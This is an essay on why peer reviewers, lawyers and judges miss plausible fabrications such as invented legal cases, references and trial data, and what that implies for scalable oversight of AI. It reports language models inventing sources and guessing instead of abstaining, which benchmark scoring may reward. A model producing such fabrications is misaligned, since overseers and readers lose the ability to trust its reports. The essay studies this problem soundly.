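# Why expert reviewers miss plausible fabrications, and what this implies for human oversight of AI

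## What is a plausible fabrication, and what do reviewers check?

A plausible fabrication is an invented source, quotation, data point or record that fits what a reader expects, so that only comparison with something outside the document exposes it. For example, a 2025 brief appealing the denial of a Social Security disability claim in the federal court for Arizona cited a case that does not exist, *Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*. The brief described it as a July 21, 2021 decision in which the court reversed a ruling that used light household chores as a reason to doubt a claimant's severe pain. The citation had a reference number in Westlaw, a commercial database of American case law, and a docket number, CV-20-00613-PHX-MTL, that ended with the initials of a judge who sits in that court.

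The court searched for the case under both numbers and found nothing. According to its order in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, Westlaw had several cases named Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security, but none from Arizona. Two more citations in the brief also attached real judges' initials to decisions that did not exist. Cronkite News reported that 12 of the 19 cases in the brief were, in the judge's words, "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported".

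Lawyers, judges, scientific peer reviewers and auditors regularly approve documents containing plausible fabrications that they could recognise as false if they looked them up. People who review the work of AI models now face the same difficulty, and these older professions have a long record of how such reviews turn out.

### Four kinds of falsehood

A false statement may be an honest error, as when an author cites a real source but miscopies the docket number or writes 2012 for 2021. It may also be a fabrication, as when someone knowingly invents a row of data or forges a bank letter. A language model can invent a source with no intent to deceive, which is usually called hallucination. The model writes by predicting what is likely to come next, and a common surname, the right court and a well-formed number are likely whether or not the case exists. A source can also be real but not say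 what the author claims.

Misuse of a real source overlaps with the other categories, since carelessness, fraud and a language model can each produce it. It is also harder to detect. Lexis, Westlaw's main competitor, plans to label suspect citations in court opinions by type. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) lists the types: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding credited to a real case. Only a wholly fictional citation turns up nothing when a reader looks it up. If a fictional case name is attached to a real citation, the citation leads to a real case, and both databases have at times linked the fake case to the real one. Someone has to read the case to discover a fictional holding.

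A reviewer can seldom tell from the page which kind of falsehood it contains. The lawyer in the Arizona case admitted that the brief cited fake, AI-generated cases, blamed an attorney assigned to prepare it, and told the judge that "at no point did we intend to mislead the Court". Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* describes a similar dispute in North Carolina, where a man suing the Defense Department said the government's brief contained fabricated quotes and misstated several holdings. The prosecutor who signed it replied that he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. Intent matters a good deal for the sanction but less for detection, except that a person who means to deceive can find out what the reviewer looks at and forge that too.

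### Reading check and source check

A reviewer can do a reading check, judging whether a claim makes sense from the text and what she already knows. She can instead do a source check, comparing the claim with something its author does not control, such as a case database, the raw data behind a table or a bank's own reply.

The *Hobbs* citation easily passes a reading check but fails a source check, which takes a minute. The Commissioner is the usual defendant in disability appeals, the docket number follows the court's own format, and disputes over household chores and pain are familiar in this area of law. A reader who knows the Arizona court will find the citation more convincing, because they will recognise the judges' initials.

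Reading checks still catch errors that no database search can, such as totals that do not add up, conclusions that do not follow and claims that contradict settled knowledge. Most of an expert's training goes into finding such errors. A search can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that the argument built on it is sound. The problem is limited to items that a person or an AI has made consistent with the rest of the document and with what the reviewer already knows.

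Source checks also vary in depth. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", which are separate tasks. In the Arizona brief, the court could not locate three of the 19 cases, but according to PPC Land's *Arizona court sanctions lawyer for AI-generated false citations*, only five to seven both existed and supported the point for which the brief cited them. A reviewer who checked only that each case existed would have caught the three invented cases and perhaps little else.

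An outside source is also useful for checking only if the fabrication hasn't entered it. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case of this kind, and attached to his opinion the text of an invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis, the two databases lawyers use to check whether a decision is real, both took in the full text and added hyperlinks to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. The companies removed the text within days.

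### Three steps to a catch

To catch a fabrication, a reviewer must select the item for a look, check it in a way that could expose it, and act on the result. If any step fails, the fabrication passes. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(catch) = P(select) × P(expose | selected) × P(act | exposed)

Each factor is conditional on the step before it, so the multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent of one another.

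Suppose a report has 20 references, one of them invented (the probabilities here are made up for illustration). A reviewer picks five references at random and looks them up, so she has a 0.25 chance of picking the invented one. If she does, she has a 0.8 chance of discovering that it is invented, because she sometimes accepts a similar title as a match. If she discovers it, she reports it with probability 0.9. Her overall chance of finding and reporting it is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18. Her colleague reads all 20 references attentively but looks up none. He is certain to read the invented one, but reading exposes a good invention with a probability of perhaps 0.05. If he is also 0.9 likely to report what he finds, his overall chance is 1 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, a quarter of hers, even though he checked four times as many references.

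The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving a step that already works adds little. If the first reviewer always reported what she found, her chance of catching the fabrication would rise from 18% to 20%. If she instead looked up all 20 references, it would rise to 72%.

Reviewers must also decide whether to act on a failed search, which can have innocent explanations. In the *Hobbs* search, Westlaw returned real cases with almost the same name from other parts of the country. A charitable reader could have assumed the lawyer had mistyped a number and moved on. Instead, in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona ordered the lawyer to show why it should not impose sanctions.

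The miss rate is the share of false items that a reviewer lets pass; for the reviewer who looks up five references, it is 82%. A false alarm is a true item that the reviewer marks as false. The base rate is the share of all items that are false, and it strongly affects how likely a warning is to be correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are false, a base rate of 2%, and a reviewer misses 40% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. She catches 12 fabrications and raises 49 false alarms, so about four out of five of her warnings are mistaken, even though she judges about 94% of the citations correctly.

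Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many false items there were. Researchers therefore run planted-error studies, in which they insert known errors into a document and count how many the reviewers report. Public tallies of fake citations in court cannot replace these studies because, as UNC Law Library points out, the tallies include only instances in which someone was caught and a court reported it.

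### What review promises

Peer review, court filings and audits provide different assurances. In peer review, an editor asks specialists whether a manuscript's methods and conclusions deserve publication. The specialists normally work from the manuscript and assume the data are honestly reported, without authenticating them. In American federal courts, the assurance comes from whoever signs a filing, who certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. The Arizona judge found that the lawyer had violated this rule. Audits provide the most assurance. Auditors give reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. They routinely seek evidence from third parties, but they do not promise to check every item.

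Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people, or weaker trusted models, judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. A peer reviewer or a judge could usually have done a good part of the work under review, but an overseer of a very capable model may not be able to. This weakens the reading check first, because that check depends entirely on what the reader already knows. A source check is weakened less, if an outside source exists and someone has time to consult it.

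### How often models guess

How much fabrication an overseer should expect depends partly on how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of difficult factual questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The questions have short, exact answers that only an expert in the field would be likely to know; one asks for the 2020 Privy Council case on remoteness of damage in contract law. The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if confident, on the grounds that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering.

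The firm's headline figure for guessing is the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate's denominator includes only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

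Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate of 11% applies to the other 42%, so it answered a little under 5% of all the questions wrongly and mostly abstained on the rest. For Claude Opus 5.5 the firm reports a net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Together with a hallucination rate of 50%, that implies about 65% correct and 17% incorrect. Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Leaving partly correct answers aside, the base rate of false answers for a reader is about one in five of those Opus chose to give, compared with about one in 14 for Carbon.

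More capable models have not reliably had lower hallucination rates. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% in October, and its successor guesses more often, although it ranks second of all models for accuracy on the same questions. Carbon was ten points more accurate than Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%. Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because Artificial Analysis has changed the questions. The firm reported 86% for GPT-5.5 in April, but on an older and larger set (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

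One likely cause of fabrication is the way developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one, which Artificial Analysis (2025) argued rewards models and the labs that train them for attempting every question. Under that scoring, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. The net score on the firm's own benchmark deducts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average and beats abstaining only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

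A model with access to a search engine or a case database can look up much of what it would otherwise guess, so the benchmark does not measure the error rate of a finished brief or report. But legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that UNC Law Library cites.

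## What do scientific peer reviewers miss?

When researchers plant serious errors in manuscripts, peer reviewers for medical journals report between a quarter and a third of them. Most of these errors are flaws in method that a careful reader could find in the text, so the studies show how well reviewers catch the problems that reading is best suited to find. Invented references and data look normal on the page, and reviewers seem to miss an even larger share of them, though the evidence is messier.

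### Planted errors

The BMJ, a general medical journal, ran an early study of this kind on its own reviewers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper the journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average they commented on two of the eight. Nobody commented on more than five, and 16% commented on none. The researchers also tested whether reviewers did better when they could not see who wrote the paper or had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and nor did whether reviewers knew they were taking part in an experiment.

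In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues published a similar test of reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They wrote a fictitious manuscript reporting a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, put ten major errors into it and sent it to the journal's reviewers. The 203 who replied missed about two thirds of these errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, although they could have discovered this by comparing two parts of the manuscript.

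In a larger study, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether training helps. They randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of peer review. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, then 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They missed 71% of the major errors at the start and 67% at the end, and training had only a slight effect. Individual reviewers varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on the first paper.

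The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of reviewer training, including the BMJ trial, with 616 reviewers in total. It found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results differed widely between trials.

Reviewers found some kinds of error much more often than others. In all three BMJ papers, they most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. One likely reason is that randomisation is a standard topic in courses on clinical trials and authors usually describe it in one place, so reviewers know what to look for and where. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

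Contradictions between different parts of a paper are much harder to spot. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Graham Cole and colleagues asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies (statements or results that could not all be true) in the tables and figures of one published article. The average reader missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Readers who spent longer or had published more papers did slightly better.

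People who practise this kind of search can do far better. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports, and a senior scientist judged what they found. The four agreed on 479 discrepancies. Of these, 62% were spotted by only one reader, 16% by two, 14% by all three, and the remaining 7% by the senior scientist. Each reader therefore found about 46% on average, and the median time per report was 23 minutes. The real rate must be lower if all four overlooked some, but it is still many times the rate in Cole's study, which suggests that how much a reader finds depends partly on what they are looking for.

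Planted errors might be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, but reviewers perform similarly on real manuscripts. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

### Did reviewers notice more than they reported?

The experiments counted only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may have noticed more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers who unknowingly received a BMJ test paper. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. She would have scored three errors out of eight, although she had judged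 the paper correctly and told the editors all they needed to know.

Reviewers who recommended rejection listed more errors than those who did not. We would expect the opposite if the counts were low because reviewers stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper, since the other reviewers had no reason to stop early and authors would need a full list to revise from. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper named its biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who did not. In Baxt's study, reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions 30%, and those who wanted to accept the paper 17%.

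Because noticing few errors is itself a reason not to reject, these comparisons cannot show how many errors Greenhalgh and others like her saw but left out. They do show that most reviewers who were willing to let a paper proceed did not mention a flaw serious enough to justify rejecting it. Cole's readers had no decision to make about the article and were asked only to find discrepancies, yet they missed nearly all of them.

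Greenhalgh also objected that the BMJ treated review as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement. She has a point, because a reviewer who finds only three of eight fatal flaws can still give the editor enough reason to reject a bad paper. Of the 199 reviewers who gave Baxt a recommendation, 117 rejected the fictitious manuscript and only 15 accepted it. Peer review therefore catches bad papers more reliably than individual errors, as long as the paper has several visible faults. A sound-looking paper with one invented reference or an invented dataset has no other obvious faults to alert the reviewer.

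### Invented references

References are a good place to measure fabrication because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared 111 million references from 2.5 million papers with scholarly databases. Some real references fail to match because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so they measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen since before language models came into wide use, and attributed the increase to the models. They estimated that papers from 2025 in four large collections contain 146,932 invented references.

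They then followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals eventually published. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there after publication. This is the closest available figure to a miss rate for invented references in journal review. It may be too high, because the sample leaves out preprints that journals rejected, including any rejected partly because of a fabrication. It may also be too low, because authors or copy-editors, rather than reviewers, may have caught some of the 14.7% that disappeared. The most prestigious tenth of biomedical journals had markedly fewer invented references and the least prestigious tenth markedly more, but there was no clear trend in between.

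The best-known count of invented references that reviewers missed comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference where at least three experts review each paper. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers. They listed 100 invented references that GPTZero staff had confirmed, in 51 or 53 papers (the report gives both numbers), or about 1% of those scanned. GPTZero sells the scanning software, so it had an interest in finding a problem. However, it published each reference with a note on what was wrong, so others can check them.

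A later audit found more, despite using a narrower definition. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong, and ignored wrong years, wrong venues and small variations in names. Roughly one in 20 of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. Some of these papers had won awards. Usually fewer than 1% of individual references were affected, but a paper has dozens of them.

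The gap between 1% and 5% probably comes from how the researchers counted. GPTZero listed only cases its staff had confirmed and described the 100 as a minimum. Russinovich and colleagues reported likely cases, which they identified with software that searched several databases and then the web. Software can wrongly flag real references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references from eight conferences, and a team of 16 spent about a month reviewing the 2,530 that their program flagged. Of these, 51.4% were real works, 19.4% were websites or other non-academic sources, and only 29.2% were invalid.

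Estimates also depend on how an invalid reference is defined. Xu and colleagues found 11 papers with an invalid reference at USENIX Security in the six years to 2025, far fewer than one in 20. But their program compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors would have passed. The true share of affected papers at these conferences in 2025 is uncertain but probably above 1%.

Other fields show the same rise. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences on language processing. They confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had at least one. These are minimum figures, because the researchers searched only for references that mentioned these conferences or the preprint server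 arXiv. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at the SIGCSE conference rose from three to 17 in one year.

Some false references have nothing to do with AI. Xu and colleagues found an invalid reference in 0.76% to 0.98% of the papers they studied from each year between 2020 and 2024, and in 1.61% of those from 2025. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real work, apparently because the "cite" button on a widely used reviewing website supplied it. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, where an author could copy the reference in good faith and a reviewer could take the listing as confirmation.

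### What the invented references look like

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts GPTZero's 100 references by what was wrong with them. The table gives an example of each type and a quick check it would pass.

| Type | Number | Example | Quick check it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: all the details are invented | 66 | A 2023 conference paper on recognising objects with event cameras | The title suits the field |
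| Partial corruption: real and invented details are mixed | 27 | A power-systems article credited to nine real co-authors who did not write it | The names are familiar |
| Hijacked identifier: the link leads to a different paper | 4 | A paper on few-shot learning with a valid preprint number | The link works |
| Placeholder: the model left a blank | 2 | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" | None |
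| Semantic hallucination: a plausible title that does not exist | 1 | A 2023 article on GPT-2 by "Nanda, N." | The title and the name both fit |

Ansari points out that a single reference often passes several of these checks. In 29 cases, a misleading identifier was a secondary feature. One reference in GPTZero's list credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with a 2015 paper called "DeepFM". The authors, year and conference belong to one real paper and the title to another, so a reviewer who looked up either the title or the other details would find a real paper. Only a reviewer who checked that they all belonged to the same paper would notice the error.

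Ansari also reports that all 100 references combined at least two types of falsehood. That finding is weak, because the coding procedure assigned each reference both a primary and a secondary type. Ansari also did all the coding alone, and the types are not clearly separated.

The placeholders are not plausible at all. Anyone who read "Firstname Lastname" in a list of authors would know that something was wrong without looking anything up. Yet two such references got past three or more reviewers, the authors' own checks and preparation for publication, most likely because nobody read those lines. Of the three steps to a catch, the one that failed was selecting the item, so better knowledge of the field would not have helped.

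### Why reviewers seldom look references up

Many reviewers don't regard checking references as their job. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about their own reviewing. Of those 30, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. When asked who is mainly responsible for accurate references, 91.5% of all respondents named the authors and 3.2% named the reviewers. The sample is small and self-selected, but the answers fit what happened at NeurIPS. In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reports the conference board's statement that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but the instruction evidently did not make them search for any.

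Reviewers also have little time to look up references. In the BMJ training trial, they spent a little under two hours on a manuscript. Papers at the language-processing conferences cite about 42 works on average, so looking them all up at a minute each would take more than a third of a two-hour review. Even if one paper in 20 contained an invented reference, a reviewer who checked every reference would find nothing in 19 out of 20 papers. NeurIPS alone received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 12,343 two years earlier, and relies on volunteers to review them. Software can now check a paper's references for a few cents, which makes it harder for conferences to justify not providing these checks but doesn't change how much a reviewer can do by hand.

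Sakai and colleagues also found that about two thirds of the papers with suspected invented references had only one or two, scattered among real ones. They suggest that only a reviewer who works on almost exactly the same topic would notice them. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac was even better placed to notice one, because it was attributed to him. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Google Scholar alerted him to a dentistry paper citing his work, but he did not recognise the reference. It resembled one of his preprints but named *Nature* as the journal.

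People who look up references catch many fake ones. A librarian named Waite suspected a problem with an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, looked up all 14 references and found that 12 did not exist (Retraction Watch, 2026). The author said she had submitted the references in error. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that do not match published ones, then checks those by hand. The head of Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks to publishers, said its software flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work. If so, publishers already stop most of them, though the company has a commercial interest in the claim.

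Ordinary review also seems to filter out some of these papers, perhaps because reviewers reject careless papers for other faults, without looking up any references. Sakai and colleagues ran their software on submissions that authors had agreed to make public. In the round linked to ACL 2025, 30.3% of these had at least one reference that the software could not match, compared with 17.7% of the papers published at the conference. For EMNLP 2025, the figures were 24.3% and 18.8%. The comparison is rough because only about one author in six had made a submission public, and hand checks confirmed an invented reference in only a tenth of the published papers that the software flagged.

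arXiv's moderators show a similar pattern. They do not systematically check references, yet Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were 4.5 times as common in the papers they rejected as in those they accepted. But because the moderators accept most submissions, an estimated 78.8% of invented references were still in accepted papers.

### Does a false reference undermine a paper?

The NeurIPS board argued that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. Sakai and colleagues similarly argue that reviewers accepted the affected papers for their substance, and that a false reference does not prove that the author used AI or acted dishonestly, since databases also contain false entries.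 They recommend that authors correct the references and that conferences not punish the authors.

In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica argues the opposite. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so readers should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, even if it was unintentional and the rest of the paper is correct. The post includes a story that supports the board's account of how such errors happen. Just before a deadline, a friend gave a model a list of correct references to reformat, and it added a nonexistent paper with the friend as a co-author. Jessica still blames authors who leave no time to check, and thinks that excusing them encourages others to take the same chance. Ansari adds that readers can still identify the source from a misprinted reference, but an invented one has no source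 to find.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the reference is for. One reader replied to the blog post that many citations are a formality, such as a statistic cited in a medical paper to show that a disease is bad. The proof or experiment in such a paper does not depend on them. In a literature review, however, the cited works are the data. Research ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, whose proposal Naddaf and Quill describe, would class invented references as misconduct when they directly support the findings of a review or a bibliometric study.

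A false reference is some evidence about the rest of the paper, although the board is right that it does not show that a result is wrong. Springer Nature's director of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that authors can sometimes document how the error arose and show that the rest of their work is reliable, but that more often the references reflect broader problems with the content. The high rate of false references among papers that arXiv's moderators rejected also suggests this. A reviewer who finds a false reference therefore has good reason to check the data and the other citations more closely, even if the reference itself supports nothing important. ArXiv is stricter with its own submissions. According to Tay, a librarian who follows AI research tools, authors may face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model wrote.

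### Invented data

Reviewers usually see averages and percentages, not the measurements behind them. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) shows how much these summaries can hide. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained a spreadsheet with the data for each patient. He called a trial a "zombie" if it contained so much false data that he thought a journal would have had to retract it.

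| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without individual patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

A typical paper reports about five characteristics of the patients at the start of a trial, as ten averages with their spreads, while the median spreadsheet Carlisle examined had 4,559 cells. He coloured the cells by value so that repeats stood out, sorted the rows in different ways, looked for recurring sequences, and tested whether the final digits were as varied as they should be. He also recalculated the results in the paper. Authors supply the spreadsheets and can invent them too, so the check is not fully independent. But thousands of invented values have to be consistent with one another in many more ways than ten averages do, and people who make up data often copy and paste.

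Part of the difference between 44% and 2% arises because trials with patient data were more likely to be suspect in the first place. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for patient data only when something had made him suspicious, which meant 16 of 314 trials. After that, the journal routinely requested it for trials from the countries that submitted the most, and he obtained it for 137 of 212.

Comparing the periods before and after the change avoids much of this problem. Carlisle found false data in 4% of trials before the change and 29% after it. If the earlier trials contained false data as often as the later ones, the old procedure missed about seven out of eight of them. The 29% may be too low, since a third of the later trials still came without a spreadsheet.

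Carlisle's judgements are also open to question. He worked alone and knew who the authors were, and he acknowledges that he may have been biased against trials from some countries. His definition of "false data" includes wrong calculations, some of which may have been honest mistakes. He placed 59% of the trials with false data in the more serious "zombie" category, a classification he describes as a matter of opinion.

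Summary tables sometimes reveal a fabrication. Carlisle identified three zombies without a spreadsheet. One reported 32 rates, and the number of patients in every one was even. In another, 21 of 23 statistical results were wrong. The third had copied its data from a published paper. But a standard statistical test on the patients' starting characteristics, which he had used to expose fraud in earlier work, was of little use here because about 84% of the trials with false data produced unremarkable results on it.

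Having the data did not guarantee detection either. Carlisle edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal published it in March 2019, before he had seen the patient data. When the spreadsheet arrived, he found blocks of copied values among its 536 rows only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. In another trial, he had the spreadsheet from the start but did not notice the repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision. The authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made up the numbers. Carlisle did not discover that three other trials shared some patients, with details altered, until he compared their spreadsheets while writing his article.

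Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 trials from the later part of Carlisle's sample to see whether anything else could have identified the worst ones. The journal had classed 35 as "problematic", their term for a zombie. All 35 had patient data available, but this is partly circular because the journal had used the data to classify them. The other features they examined gave little help. The problematic trials came from single hospitals or centres and had somewhat fewer authors, who had registered them in advance about as often as others did.

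The researchers also used a standard tool to judge the risk of bias in each trial's design. It rated 34% of the problematic trials as high risk, compared with 44% of a group with milder concerns. A person who invents data can just as easily describe a well-designed trial, so a reviewer who focuses on methods may even find the invented trial reassuring. *Anaesthesia* has since expanded its data requests. For nine months in 2023 and 2024, its editors asked for patient data and statistical code for every trial they sent to reviewers, according to *Ask, and it shall be given you*.

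Knowing the subject can sometimes make a reader suspicious of a paper when knowing statistics does not. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper about an AI tool at a large materials company. The paper described a randomised rollout to 1,018 scientists and reported that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, praised it publicly, and newspapers covered it widely.

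According to *The Wall Street Journal*, a computer scientist with experience in materials science approached Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. He asked how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had not heard of could have made such gains. The two economists could not resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which began an internal review. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv.

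Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but the journal had not published it, so the case does not show that its reviewers would have missed the problem. The economists who praised the paper were well qualified to judge its statistics, and the statistics looked convincing. The person who questioned it could compare its story with what he knew of materials research. He did not need the data to become suspicious, but it took an investigation by MIT to settle the matter. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its findings, so outsiders do not know exactly what its investigators checked.

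## How do invented cases get past lawyers and judges?

Lawyers and judges are better placed than scientific reviewers to catch an invented source, because a citation is quick to look up and opposing lawyers can gain a good deal by showing that a case cited by the other side doesn't exist. Yet invented cases have gotten past the lawyers on both sides and into signed court orders. Judges who discover one often write down who read it and what each reader did, so court records show where the checking failed more clearly than the peer review studies do.

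### One invented case and its readers

*Torres Campos v. Munoz* began as a dispute in San Diego over a dog named Kyra. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody, and his former partner, Leslie Munoz, refused. Her cousin Roxanne Bonar, a lawyer, represented her for free. The Court of Appeal described what happened next in a March 2026 opinion, which the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints in full.

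Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer that she would rely on two precedents, *Marriage of Twigg* (1984) and *Marriage of Teegarden* (1995). Neither case exists. *Twigg* came from a Reddit article about pet custody by the blogger "Sassafras Patterdale", who described it as a "watershed" decision of the California Supreme Court. The volume and page cited for it belong to a criminal case, *People v. Mozingo*. There is a real *Teegarden*, but it dates from 1986, has a different citation and concerns financial support for a husband with lupus. Bonar later conceded that she might have got some of her information from AI tools.

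Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the family court and added that it applied to pets. Torres's side filed a reply that disputed parts of her declaration but did not mention the case. After a hearing in September 2024, a court commissioner acting as a temporary judge ruled against Torres and told Torres's lawyer to draft the formal order. She cited both invented cases in her draft to support the decision against her own client, and the commissioner signed it.

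By then Torres's lawyer had seen *Twigg* cited in the letter, the declaration and her own draft, and the commissioner had seen it in the declaration and the draft. Neither seems to have looked it up, and part of the reason may be what they were reading for. The commissioner had already ruled orally and approved the draft as matching that ruling, which it did whether or not the cases in it were real. Torres's lawyer was recording the commissioner's decision rather than making her own argument.

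Torres appealed, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in August 2025 because he had not filed an opening brief. He asked the court to reinstate it. Bonar cited both cases again in opposing the request, and the court denied it. Torres's side did not point out that the cases were invented until its second request, about a year after the hearing.

Bonar called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and blamed "inadequate database searches". She supplied two more citations for *Twigg* and an exact date, July 5, 1984, all false. She said the *Teegarden* citation was a typing error for the 1986 decision, which she described as if it supported her. To someone reading only her filing, *Twigg* would have looked better documented than before. The court then ordered her to produce a copy of *Twigg* from an official reporter, a printed series of court rulings, and she admitted that the case did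 not exist.

In her defence, Bonar said she had assumed that citations in the family court's official record "had already been vetted". But *Twigg* had entered that record through her own client's declaration, so the court order she relied on was repeating her own side's claim. Someone unconnected to the case who found *Twigg* in that order would have had even more reason to trust it. Westlaw and Lexis similarly made the invented *Varghese* decision look more credible when they added its text to their databases. A source check therefore has to reach the decision itself, since many documents may cite a false case only because an earlier one did.

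The Court of Appeal held that the family court had abused its discretion by relying on fictional cases, but left the order in place because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and raised no objection. It fined Bonar $5,000, more than in two recent similar cases, mainly because she had defended *Twigg* with new falsehoods after the other side exposed it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia appeal court reversed an order that cited fake cases, because it could not properly review a decision not based on real law.

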